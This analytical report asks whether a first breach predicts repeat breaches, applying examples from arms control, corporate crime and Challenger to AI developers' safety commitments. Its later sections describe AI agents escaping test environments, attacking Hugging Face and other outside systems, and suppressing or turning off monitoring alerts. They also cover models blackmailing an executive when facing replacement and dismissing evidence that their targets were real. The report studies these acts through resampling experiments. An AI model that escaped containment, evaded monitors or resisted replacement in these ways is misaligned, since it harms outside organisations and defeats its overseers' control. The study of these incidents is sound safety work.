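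In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that a government considering a violation will ask how other governments would respond if they caught it. Those governments might find the evidence unclear, or be unwilling to pay for rearmament or risk a confrontation. If so, even good monitoring won't deter much. A second violation may therefore be as much evidence about the response to the first as about the violator.

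### Companies that offend again

Violations of business law are heavily concentrated in a small share of companies. Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, in *Corporate Crime* (1980), examined federal enforcement actions against the largest American companies in 1975 and 1976. About 40% of the 477 manufacturers had none. Just 38 companies accounted for 52% of the manufacturers' violations, averaging 23.5 each, compared with under four across all 477. If every company had the same risk of a violation, chance could not plausibly produce such a gap.

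But the women in the shell factory did similar work for the same five weeks, whereas these companies did very different kinds of work. A large oil refiner has more pipes that can leak, and more inspectors looking for leaks, than a maker of greeting cards. The oil, car and drug industries accounted for nearly half of the violations. An observer would need to compare a company with others of similar size in the same industry before calling it unusually lawless.

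In October 2021, Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This isn't the chance that a first offender will offend again, which depends on how many companies settled once and never settled again.

A company with several violations may have committed them all before it was caught. The economist John Connor's *Recidivism Revealed* (2010) counted hundreds of companies that had joined more than one price-fixing cartel. *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011), by Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett of the Justice Department, objected that this is not recidivism if the cartels ran at the same time or came before any punishment. They looked for offenders who had joined another cartel after being convicted in the United States since mid-1999,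 and reported finding none. Undetected cartels could change that result, and officials have an interest in showing that their penalties work. Still, a company may be likely to offend until its first conviction and much less likely afterwards, and a simple count of violations would miss that change.

The Justice Department has tried to allow for some of this in its rules. Under guidance that Monaco issued in 2022, prosecutors should give less weight to criminal settlements more than ten years old and civil ones more than five years old. Earlier misconduct counts for more if it involved the same managers or had the same root causes. Prosecutors should compare the record of a company in a heavily regulated industry with those of similar companies.

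### When a tolerated exception becomes the rule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how an organisation's response to a first deviation can make later ones more likely. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed the joints between their sections. Engineers designed the joints expecting hot gas to cause no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found damage on one ring. They analysed it and concluded that the joint had enough margin for safety, and the flights continued.

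When damage appeared again, it was no longer a surprise, and earlier safe flights made it seem acceptable. Engineers and managers gradually accepted more damage. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a joint failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that people mostly followed NASA's procedures, but those procedures allowed them to redefine a departure from the design as normal. She didn't find managers knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule, so a check for broken rules could have found very little wrong before the disaster.

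This is state dependence, because accepting the first damaged ring changed the standard for judging the next one. Repairing the joint would have restored the original standard, whereas judging the damage acceptable made it likely that NASA would accept damage again. An outside observer should therefore pay close attention to what an organisation does after a first deviation. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia* saw a similar pattern in how NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle during launch.

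Vaughan explains how such a process can happen, but not how often it does. She started from a disaster and worked backwards. Organisations accept small anomalies all the time, usually without any disaster, and researchers rarely study those cases. An accepted anomaly is a good reason to look at the organisation's reasoning, but it isn't enough to predict a catastrophe.

### How observers explain a first violation

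The psychologist Harold Kelley suggested in the 1960s that people explain an act by making three comparisons. Imagine a company that releases a product without the safety tests it promised:

- *Consensus*: do other companies also skip promised tests? If nearly all of them do, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as competition.
- *Distinctiveness*: does this company skip them for its other products? If it does so only for one, the cause may be something about that product or the team behind it.
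- *Consistency*: does the company skip them whenever it releases this kind of product? If it has often done the tests before, some temporary circumstance is a more likely cause.

People should blame the company itself most when it skips the tests repeatedly and for all its products while other companies run them. If every company skips the tests, this one deserves less of the blame, but it will probably skip them again, and so will its competitors.

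After a single violation, an observer usually doesn't know whether the actor behaves this way consistently. Kelley thought people then rely on what they know about the possible causes. They give less weight to the actor's character if some outside pressure could also explain the act, and more weight if the actor did it despite pressure not to. In Tomz's theory, lenders reason this way when they excuse a borrower who defaults during a slump and think better of one who pays during a slump.

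Observers also care whether a failure was one of *competence* (ability) or *integrity* (honesty and principle). In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had broken them on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising restored trust better when the accusation was about competence, and denial did when it was about integrity.

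Kim and colleagues explain this by how much people infer from one act. Competent people make mistakes, so one mistake doesn't prove that somebody is incompetent, and an apology suggests that the person will learn from it. Honest people are expected never to cheat, so admitting to cheating once seems to prove that somebody is dishonest. In terms of likelihood ratios, observers treat a dishonest act as much more probable from a dishonest person than from an honest one, but a mistake as only somewhat more probable from an incompetent person than from a competent one.

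The result also gives a dishonest company a reason to deny everything, which makes denials less informative. But denial is risky, because another experiment found that trust recovered better after an apology than after a denial if later evidence showed that the accused was guilty. The reverse was true if the evidence showed innocence.

A breach that involves deception can damage trust for longer than an equally harmful breach that doesn't. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a game in which they repeatedly chose whether to entrust money to a partner, who could return some of it or keep it all. After a partner behaved selfishly, a series of trustworthy actions could restore trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered during the game, even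 after a promise, an apology and consistently good behaviour.

These experiments measured trust, not whether trusting was wise. They don't show how often people who lie once will lie again, or that an honest but careless actor is safer. A surgeon who carelessly operates on the wrong patient is more dangerous to a hospital than one who files a dishonest expense claim. The experiments were also short and studied individuals, whereas a company contains many people, some of whom may not have known about the violation.

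### What carries over to AI developers

Tomz's distinction between good and bad times applies fairly directly to AI developers. A developer that breaks a promise when it has plenty of money and no close competitor is more likely to do so again than one that breaks it under extreme pressure. But pressure is a weak excuse in an industry where a rival is nearly always about to launch something, because a fair-weather developer, which keeps its promises only in good times, would still break them often.

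The argument about shallow treaties also applies, since routine reports require little of a developer. If a developer has separate reputations for different kinds of commitment, as Downs and Jones argue states do, a late report is mainly a reason to doubt its other deadlines. It is weaker evidence about whether the developer protects its models from theft, unless the same understaffed team is responsible for both.

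Numbers such as default rates don't carry over to AI developers. Tomz and Wright's data cover more than 17,000 country-years, whereas twelve developers that each launched four major models a year would produce only 96 launches in two years. If the developers broke a commitment in 5% of launches, observers would have about five breaches to study, with only a short history after each. Observers could hardly separate the effects of the breaches from lasting differences between the companies.

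Waiting for more data helps less with AI companies than with countries, because the companies keep changing. If a third of the people responsible for safety leave each year, only about 30% of the original group remain after three years, and the company's old record mostly reflects people who have left. That record should therefore count for less, as it does after a change of chief executive, unless the company still uses the same procedures.

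A released AI model usually retains little from one task to the next, so its tendency to breach stays the same, and a first breach is unlikely to cause a second. The developer, however, can change for better or worse. It may repair its tests after a breach, or it may decide that the breach did no harm and that the next launch can go ahead on the same terms.

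## What did AI developers do after a first breach?

The most useful evidence about how a developer responds to a breach is what it did the next time a similar commitment came due. The table lists six cases from 2025 and 2026. Two rest on allegations by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their promises. Google argued that its deadline had not arrived. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which critics call breaking a promise.

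| Commitment | Breach or alleged breach | Company's explanation | Next comparable occasion | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: publish safety information on major new models | Disputed: Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came about three weeks after its public release in March 2025 | The release was experimental | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), then Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Flash's report was late too; Gemini 3 Pro's card appeared on launch day |
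| xAI: finish its safety framework by 10 May 2025 | Published it on 20 August | No public acknowledgement when the date passed | Grok 4 (July 2025), then Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4's model card came six weeks late; Grok 4.1 narrowly met the framework's honesty limit |
| OpenAI: add safeguards to models with "High" hacking ability | Alleged: GPT-5.3-Codex lacked some of them (February 2026) | The wording was ambiguous and the safeguards weren't required | Releases from June 2026, under a new framework | A new allegation (next row) |
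| OpenAI: give each new model a risk tier in four categories | Alleged: no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview (June 2026) | "Confident" that it complies with the law | GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) | Alleged: no tiers for either |
| OpenAI: test its models in secure, monitored environments | Agents escaped in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face | Its safeguards were too weak for such capable agents | Training under the new safeguards of August 2026 | An agent reached the internet on 20 September |
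| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | Alleged: it broke this promise by dropping it in February 2026 | Pausing alone wouldn't help while rivals continued | Security incidents in summer 2026 | It first saw no need to slow down, then paused some training |

### Late safety documents

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety testing of new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a *model card*, the developer's summary of a model's abilities and test results. Google said the release was experimental and the documents would follow.

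If that explanation is right, Google should also have released later previews without documents. It did so with Gemini 2.5 Flash in April. But in November it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day, even though that was also a preview. Criticism may have changed Google's practice, or its staff may have had more time. If criticism was the cause, the improvement could fade once people stop checking.

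xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline by more than three months. In the meantime it released Grok 4, whose model card also came late, so an observer who had treated the missed deadline as a sign of a wider habit would have been right about the next document.

In the finished framework, xAI made an unusually precise promise to release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts answers it gives without pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and Grok 4.1, in its reasoning mode, in 49%. xAI kept its promise, but, like a shallow treaty, a 50% limit requires very little. Observers would learn much more from whether xAI released a model that scored 51%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at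 xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

### The claims under California's AI law

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. In February, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating the law, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in hacking ability, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model escaping human control. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods.

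In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which led to a new dispute. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving every new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers.

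OpenAI says it complies, and that the new document only explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. This gap was significant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on GPT-5.6.

Anyone can check whether a model's documentation includes a tier, so the dispute is mainly about what the law requires. The three omissions also probably reflect a single decision. If OpenAI's lawyers believe the older framework is enough, that would explain all three, and the next model will probably lack tiers too. This makes the omission easy to predict, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would break a promise it accepted as binding.

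The penalty for each violation is at most $1 million, so three violations would cost OpenAI no more than $3 million. That is unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on training.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the lawsuit

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their research environment during a test of hacking ability. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

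OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored this work in stages. On 18 August it announced broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI slowed down because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

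The company also described new safeguards:

- It separated risky work from the internet, so that one compromised program would not be enough to give an agent access.
- It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.
- If the monitor reported a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity.

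Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. He wrote in a post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described Astra as the company's most aligned model so far. The evidence included a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, run without OpenAI's product safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra that week.

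On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July attack, but Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed such access was impossible. The monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours because it didn't stop automatically as expected and staff were unsure whether to stop it.

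OpenAI then found that other agents had reached outside services in a similar way. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor had underrated the severity of some of these cases. OpenAI began notifying dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or caused other unwanted effects.

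On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted outside their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced a second pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved in the 20 September incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

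Training may have resumed on 1 October, the date given in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), an article on Radar Digital, a small technology site. Early that month, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. He blames a culture of putting growth ahead of safety and accuses the company of withholding information from his investigators. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

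Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices he calls risky, which could exceed the penalties. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

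### Was OpenAI serious?

*Path to Astra* says that responsible development requires "a willingness to slow down" when protections are insufficient. The strongest evidence that OpenAI has this willingness is that it shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with Anthropic and, according to Axios, preparing for an expected IPO.

But by late September, there were also other reasons to delay. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Even a company that cared only about its share price might have shelved the model to avoid another scandal.

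Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety-minded company would shelve such a model 90% of the time. A company that cared mainly about launches might do so 10% of the time in a quiet year but 45% of the time under this much scrutiny. An observer who began with even odds should be 90% sure the company was safety-minded if it shelved the model in a quiet year, but only 67% sure if it did so under scrutiny. A sacrifice is weaker evidence of a company's motives when there is strong outside pressure to make it.

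Whether the repeated failures were relapses also depends on when they happened. Bonta's complaint lists similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July, but some of them happened earlier. One OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this only in August. Because the incident came before the August safeguards, it isn't evidence that they failed. It does mean that the Hugging Face attack was the first breach the public heard about, rather than the first to occur.

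Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the figure is right, it is very hard to call the attack an isolated error. But calculating a breach rate would also require the number of test runs, and the figure may combine serious attacks with trivial ones. Judging whether control was getting better or worse would require the dates of the incidents.

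The incident on 20 September is therefore more informative about the repairs than most of the 80 incidents. It happened about a month after OpenAI described its stronger isolation and monitoring, and the agent still found a way out. Detection worked much better than in July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, but stopping the agent did not work much better. If the alert belonged in the highest category, staff exceeded their own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

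OpenAI can be serious about safety and still be bad at containing its agents. An observer could reasonably become more confident that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, and less confident that it can keep agents inside a test environment. The forecast about containment matters more for Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test. Holding back a release doesn't protect outsiders if OpenAI keeps training similar models with the same weaknesses.

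Both sides in the lawsuit attribute the attack partly to missing safeguards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, and Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removes such safeguards during research. Developers need to test what a model can do without them, so the same danger will return with every more capable model unless the environment around the model improves at least as fast as the model's capabilities.

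OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some support. Claude broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to control the models they test. But if the weakness is common, we should expect more incidents from the other developers without expecting fewer from OpenAI. The complaint also doesn't answer the allegations that OpenAI itself misled the public and withheld information.

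### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Instead, Anthropic publishes safety goals and risk reports, and judges whether the benefits of going ahead exceed the risks.

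Anthropic's change was a revision of its commitment rather than a violation. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic announced this one instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. The critics' main complaint isn't that Anthropic skipped a required pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises all the same. He thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, and he accepts that abandoning the old policy might even have been right. But he thinks that a company still owes a price for breaking its word, and that the right to revise the text doesn't settle what it had promised. He has several reasons:

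- Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. When a critic said that it didn't make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands.
- People relied on those assurances. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.
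- The new policy goes well beyond the old exception. Version 2 said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under version 3, Anthropic may get there first unless its rivals have committed to hold back.
- It had happened before. Many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI abilities, which it later did. Its defenders then said that it had never strictly promised this.

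Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. He argued that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors were "blazing ahead". It would probably lose its influence over the technology, and the world would be no safer. He said that if its competitors were all openly doing the right thing, Anthropic would match or exceed their precautions.

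Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments. In Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky argues that companies know so little about future AI that they will sometimes bind themselves to the wrong rules. He also sees little political support for slowing AI down. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment than other employees did.

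Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes much of the criticism. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the company and its staff made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He also says that early discussion of something like version 3 was open to staff from January 2025. Outsiders therefore relied for about a year on a policy that people inside Anthropic knew might be replaced.

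Kaplan and Karnofsky mostly defend the decision to change course, whereas Mowshowitz mostly objects to the earlier assurances, so both sides could be right. Anthropic might have been wise to drop the rule in 2026 but wrong to let people think in 2023 that it never would. The disagreement over the word "promise" makes little difference to the forecast. The commitment was supposed to constrain Anthropic when competition made pausing hard, and Anthropic removed it because of competition. An observer should expect other commitments that are hard for Anthropic to keep to be open to revision.

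The open revision counts in Anthropic's favour in one respect. It warned customers and regulators, which a secret violation would not have done, and it suggests that Anthropic is more likely to withdraw its next inconvenient commitment publicly than to hide a breach of it.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. In mid-August 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its first slowdown, Anthropic insisted that its precautions were strong enough for it to continue. But on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. That is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3, although a partial pause after an embarrassing incident is a much easier test than stopping before anything has gone wrong.

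### Differences between companies and a shared retreat

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that Google and others began making in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator by the end of 2024.

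The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13%. If every company faced the same pressures, a gap this large would suggest that they differed in how seriously they took their promises.

The companies' situations differed, though. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had only about five months to show results. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models, so promises to protect their own models are less relevant to them. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The scores of these more similar companies differ much less than those of OpenAI and Apple.

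Scores were particularly low for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish how they kept their commitments.

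OpenAI's top score of 83.3% did not predict good containment in 2026, because the study mostly rewarded published evidence of activities such as testing and reporting, and none of its indicators measured whether agents could escape from a research environment. A customer who treated the score as a general grade for trustworthiness would have expected too much.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, provides evidence of a common cause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

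Five of the nine companies had published full safety frameworks, and four of those five had retreated in this way. The fifth, xAI, had thresholds that the reviewers considered effectively non-binding. By Kelley's consensus comparison, the most likely cause is therefore something the companies share, such as competition, which continues.

The four companies may also have influenced each other. If a company's pledge depends on its rivals' restraint, one rival's retreat can release it from its promise. The four changes would then be closer to one event that spread than to four separate decisions. Influence could also work in the other direction, because a credible commitment by one leading company would remove some of the others' reasons for refusing to commit.

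Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gives reasons for caution about the Index. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, several reviewers share its concerns, and only five companies answered its survey. Mistral, which came last, argued that the method penalises companies that let customers run and modify their models. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

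The Index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then paused twice in three months, and Anthropic paused some of its training, although both had weakened their written pledges to pause. Public incidents did more to slow the companies that summer than their pledges had, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to pause before harm occurs.

### How much six cases can establish

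The number of repeated breaches in the table depends on which later occasion counts as comparable. Four developers' breaches remain if we exclude Anthropic's revision and the February dispute over wording, and accept the Midas Project's claim about risk tiers. Two of the four recurred if the comparable releases for Google and xAI were Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, but all four did if they were the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.

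An observer with no idea how often a first breach is followed by another might start by treating every rate as equally probable. Two repeats in four cases would then give a 95% range of 15% to 85% for the true rate, and four in four would give a range of 48% to more than 99%. Both ranges are too wide to be of much use, and the real uncertainty is even greater because the calculation assumes the cases are independent and typical.

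These six cases are hard to generalize from. Three of them concern OpenAI, which may reflect its habits but also how closely journalists and watchdogs follow it. Late model cards and escaped agents are very different kinds of breach. The companies are also changing quickly. Between the winter and summer editions of the Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

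The table also includes only promises that someone noticed a company breaking or withdrawing. To estimate how much a first breach raises the chance of a second, an observer would need a record of every launch and training run to which a commitment applied, including those where the developer kept it. Outsiders could compile that record for public documents such as model cards, but for containment they would need the developers' internal logs, which Bonta is now trying to obtain from OpenAI in court.

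## Was an AI system's bad act a chance event or a tendency?

Investigators can rerun the situation in which an AI model acted badly, because the developer usually keeps both the model and a text record of what it read, wrote and did. They can cut the record off just before the bad act, give the earlier part to the same model and let it continue. The model has no memory of what it did after that point, whereas a human employee would remember the first occasion and what people said about it. Nobody can rerun a company's launch decision in this way to find out what the company would have done on the same day with a little more time or a little less competition.

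A language model draws each *token*, a word or part of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, so two runs from identical text soon diverge, and the system may act differently in each. Researchers use *resampling*, which means rerunning the system many times from the same text, to estimate how likely an act was by counting how often it recurs. They can also edit one thing in the record, such as a warning, before resampling. If the count changes, the act depended on what they edited.

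Researchers can learn a lot from just a few dozen reruns. If a model repeats an act in ten of 100 reruns, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 17%, a much narrower range than six corporate cases could give.

But the rate applies only from the chosen point onwards. Suppose a model runs into a certain problem in one task out of 200, and attacks an outside system in 90% of reruns from that point. Across all its tasks, it attacks about once in 220 tasks. It would be fair to call the problem a rare accident and attacking in response to it a tendency.

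### One record is one draw

Many investigators study a single *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is inadequate, because it is only one sample from a wide distribution of reasoning the model could have written.

Macar and colleagues' main example is a test scenario in which a model facing replacement learns of an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. Models that blackmail the executive often write that their own survival comes first, so self-preservation seems to be the cause. Macar and colleagues checked this with four openly available models. For each model, they took 20 records that ended in blackmail and ran the model 100 times from each sentence.

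A model may repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind of statement. Removing them from the whole chain of thought hardly changed the outcomes. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had more effect. The researchers conclude that the statements about self-preservation were closer to a justification after the fact than a cause.

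That conclusion is about the sentences in the model's reasoning, and the threat of replacement, which was still in its instructions, could have influenced the model without appearing there. Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. They gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked out cases where the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model longer and longer portions of this reasoning to continue from. The more of the reasoning it was given, the more often it chose the hinted answer. This was usually because the hint had slightly biased many steps, not because of any single sentence.

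Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found a similar gap between what influences a model and what it writes. They asked models to judge who was at fault in personal disputes. When they added a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of 500 responses mentioned the suggestion.

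### Why Anthropic changed its reading

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models' break-ins were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In August, it found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In September, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned. The incidents were as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
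- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outsider's system after its own target went offline.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried and failed to end its task.

All four models had instructions stating that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The July reading relied on the models' own reasoning, in which some kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

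The new assessment identifies two faults. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and *recklessness* means continuing a task even though it could do harm. Anthropic's main evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. The company showed separate copies of the model each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

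Some gap would be reasonable even without bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while Mythos 5 had been told at the start that it had no internet access. Suppose Mythos 5 initially put the probability that it was in a simulation at 99%, and each result was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such result, the probability should have fallen to 97%. After five independent results, it should have fallen to 29%, and Mythos 5 received far more than five. The results weren't independent, since a very good imitation of the internet would have produced all of them. But a model that gave this possibility serious weight could have tested it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

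Mythos 5's answers to questions are also hard to explain as honest mistakes. In one rerun, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%, although it had received no new evidence. Across all cases where it admitted some possibility of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

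Mythos 5's answers also depended heavily on when in the task Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model committed itself to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. That figure later fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real grew.

### What the model wrote and what it did

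Anthropic then edited the record to see what would stop Mythos 5. The researchers chose two moments, one before the model had done anything harmful and one when it was about to commit to its plan, and added clues that the systems were real. In reruns from the second moment, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time without the clues and 88% with them. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without the clues. In reruns from the first moment, it acted outside the exercise between 74% and 89% of the time in every version.

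Only an unambiguous statement had much effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

So whether the victims were real did affect what the model did. It seems to have followed something like a rule against attacking systems that were certainly real, but its threshold for treating them as real was far too high. This makes a repeat likely wherever the evidence is strong but not conclusive. A model that does something harmful in 45% of such cases has a tendency to do it, even though the act could easily not have happened on the day.

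Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because it had already started. In the reruns used for this test, it never stopped without a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it read before acting, 55% of the time when it had taken one step since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three steps. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single warning at the start would probably not have been enough.

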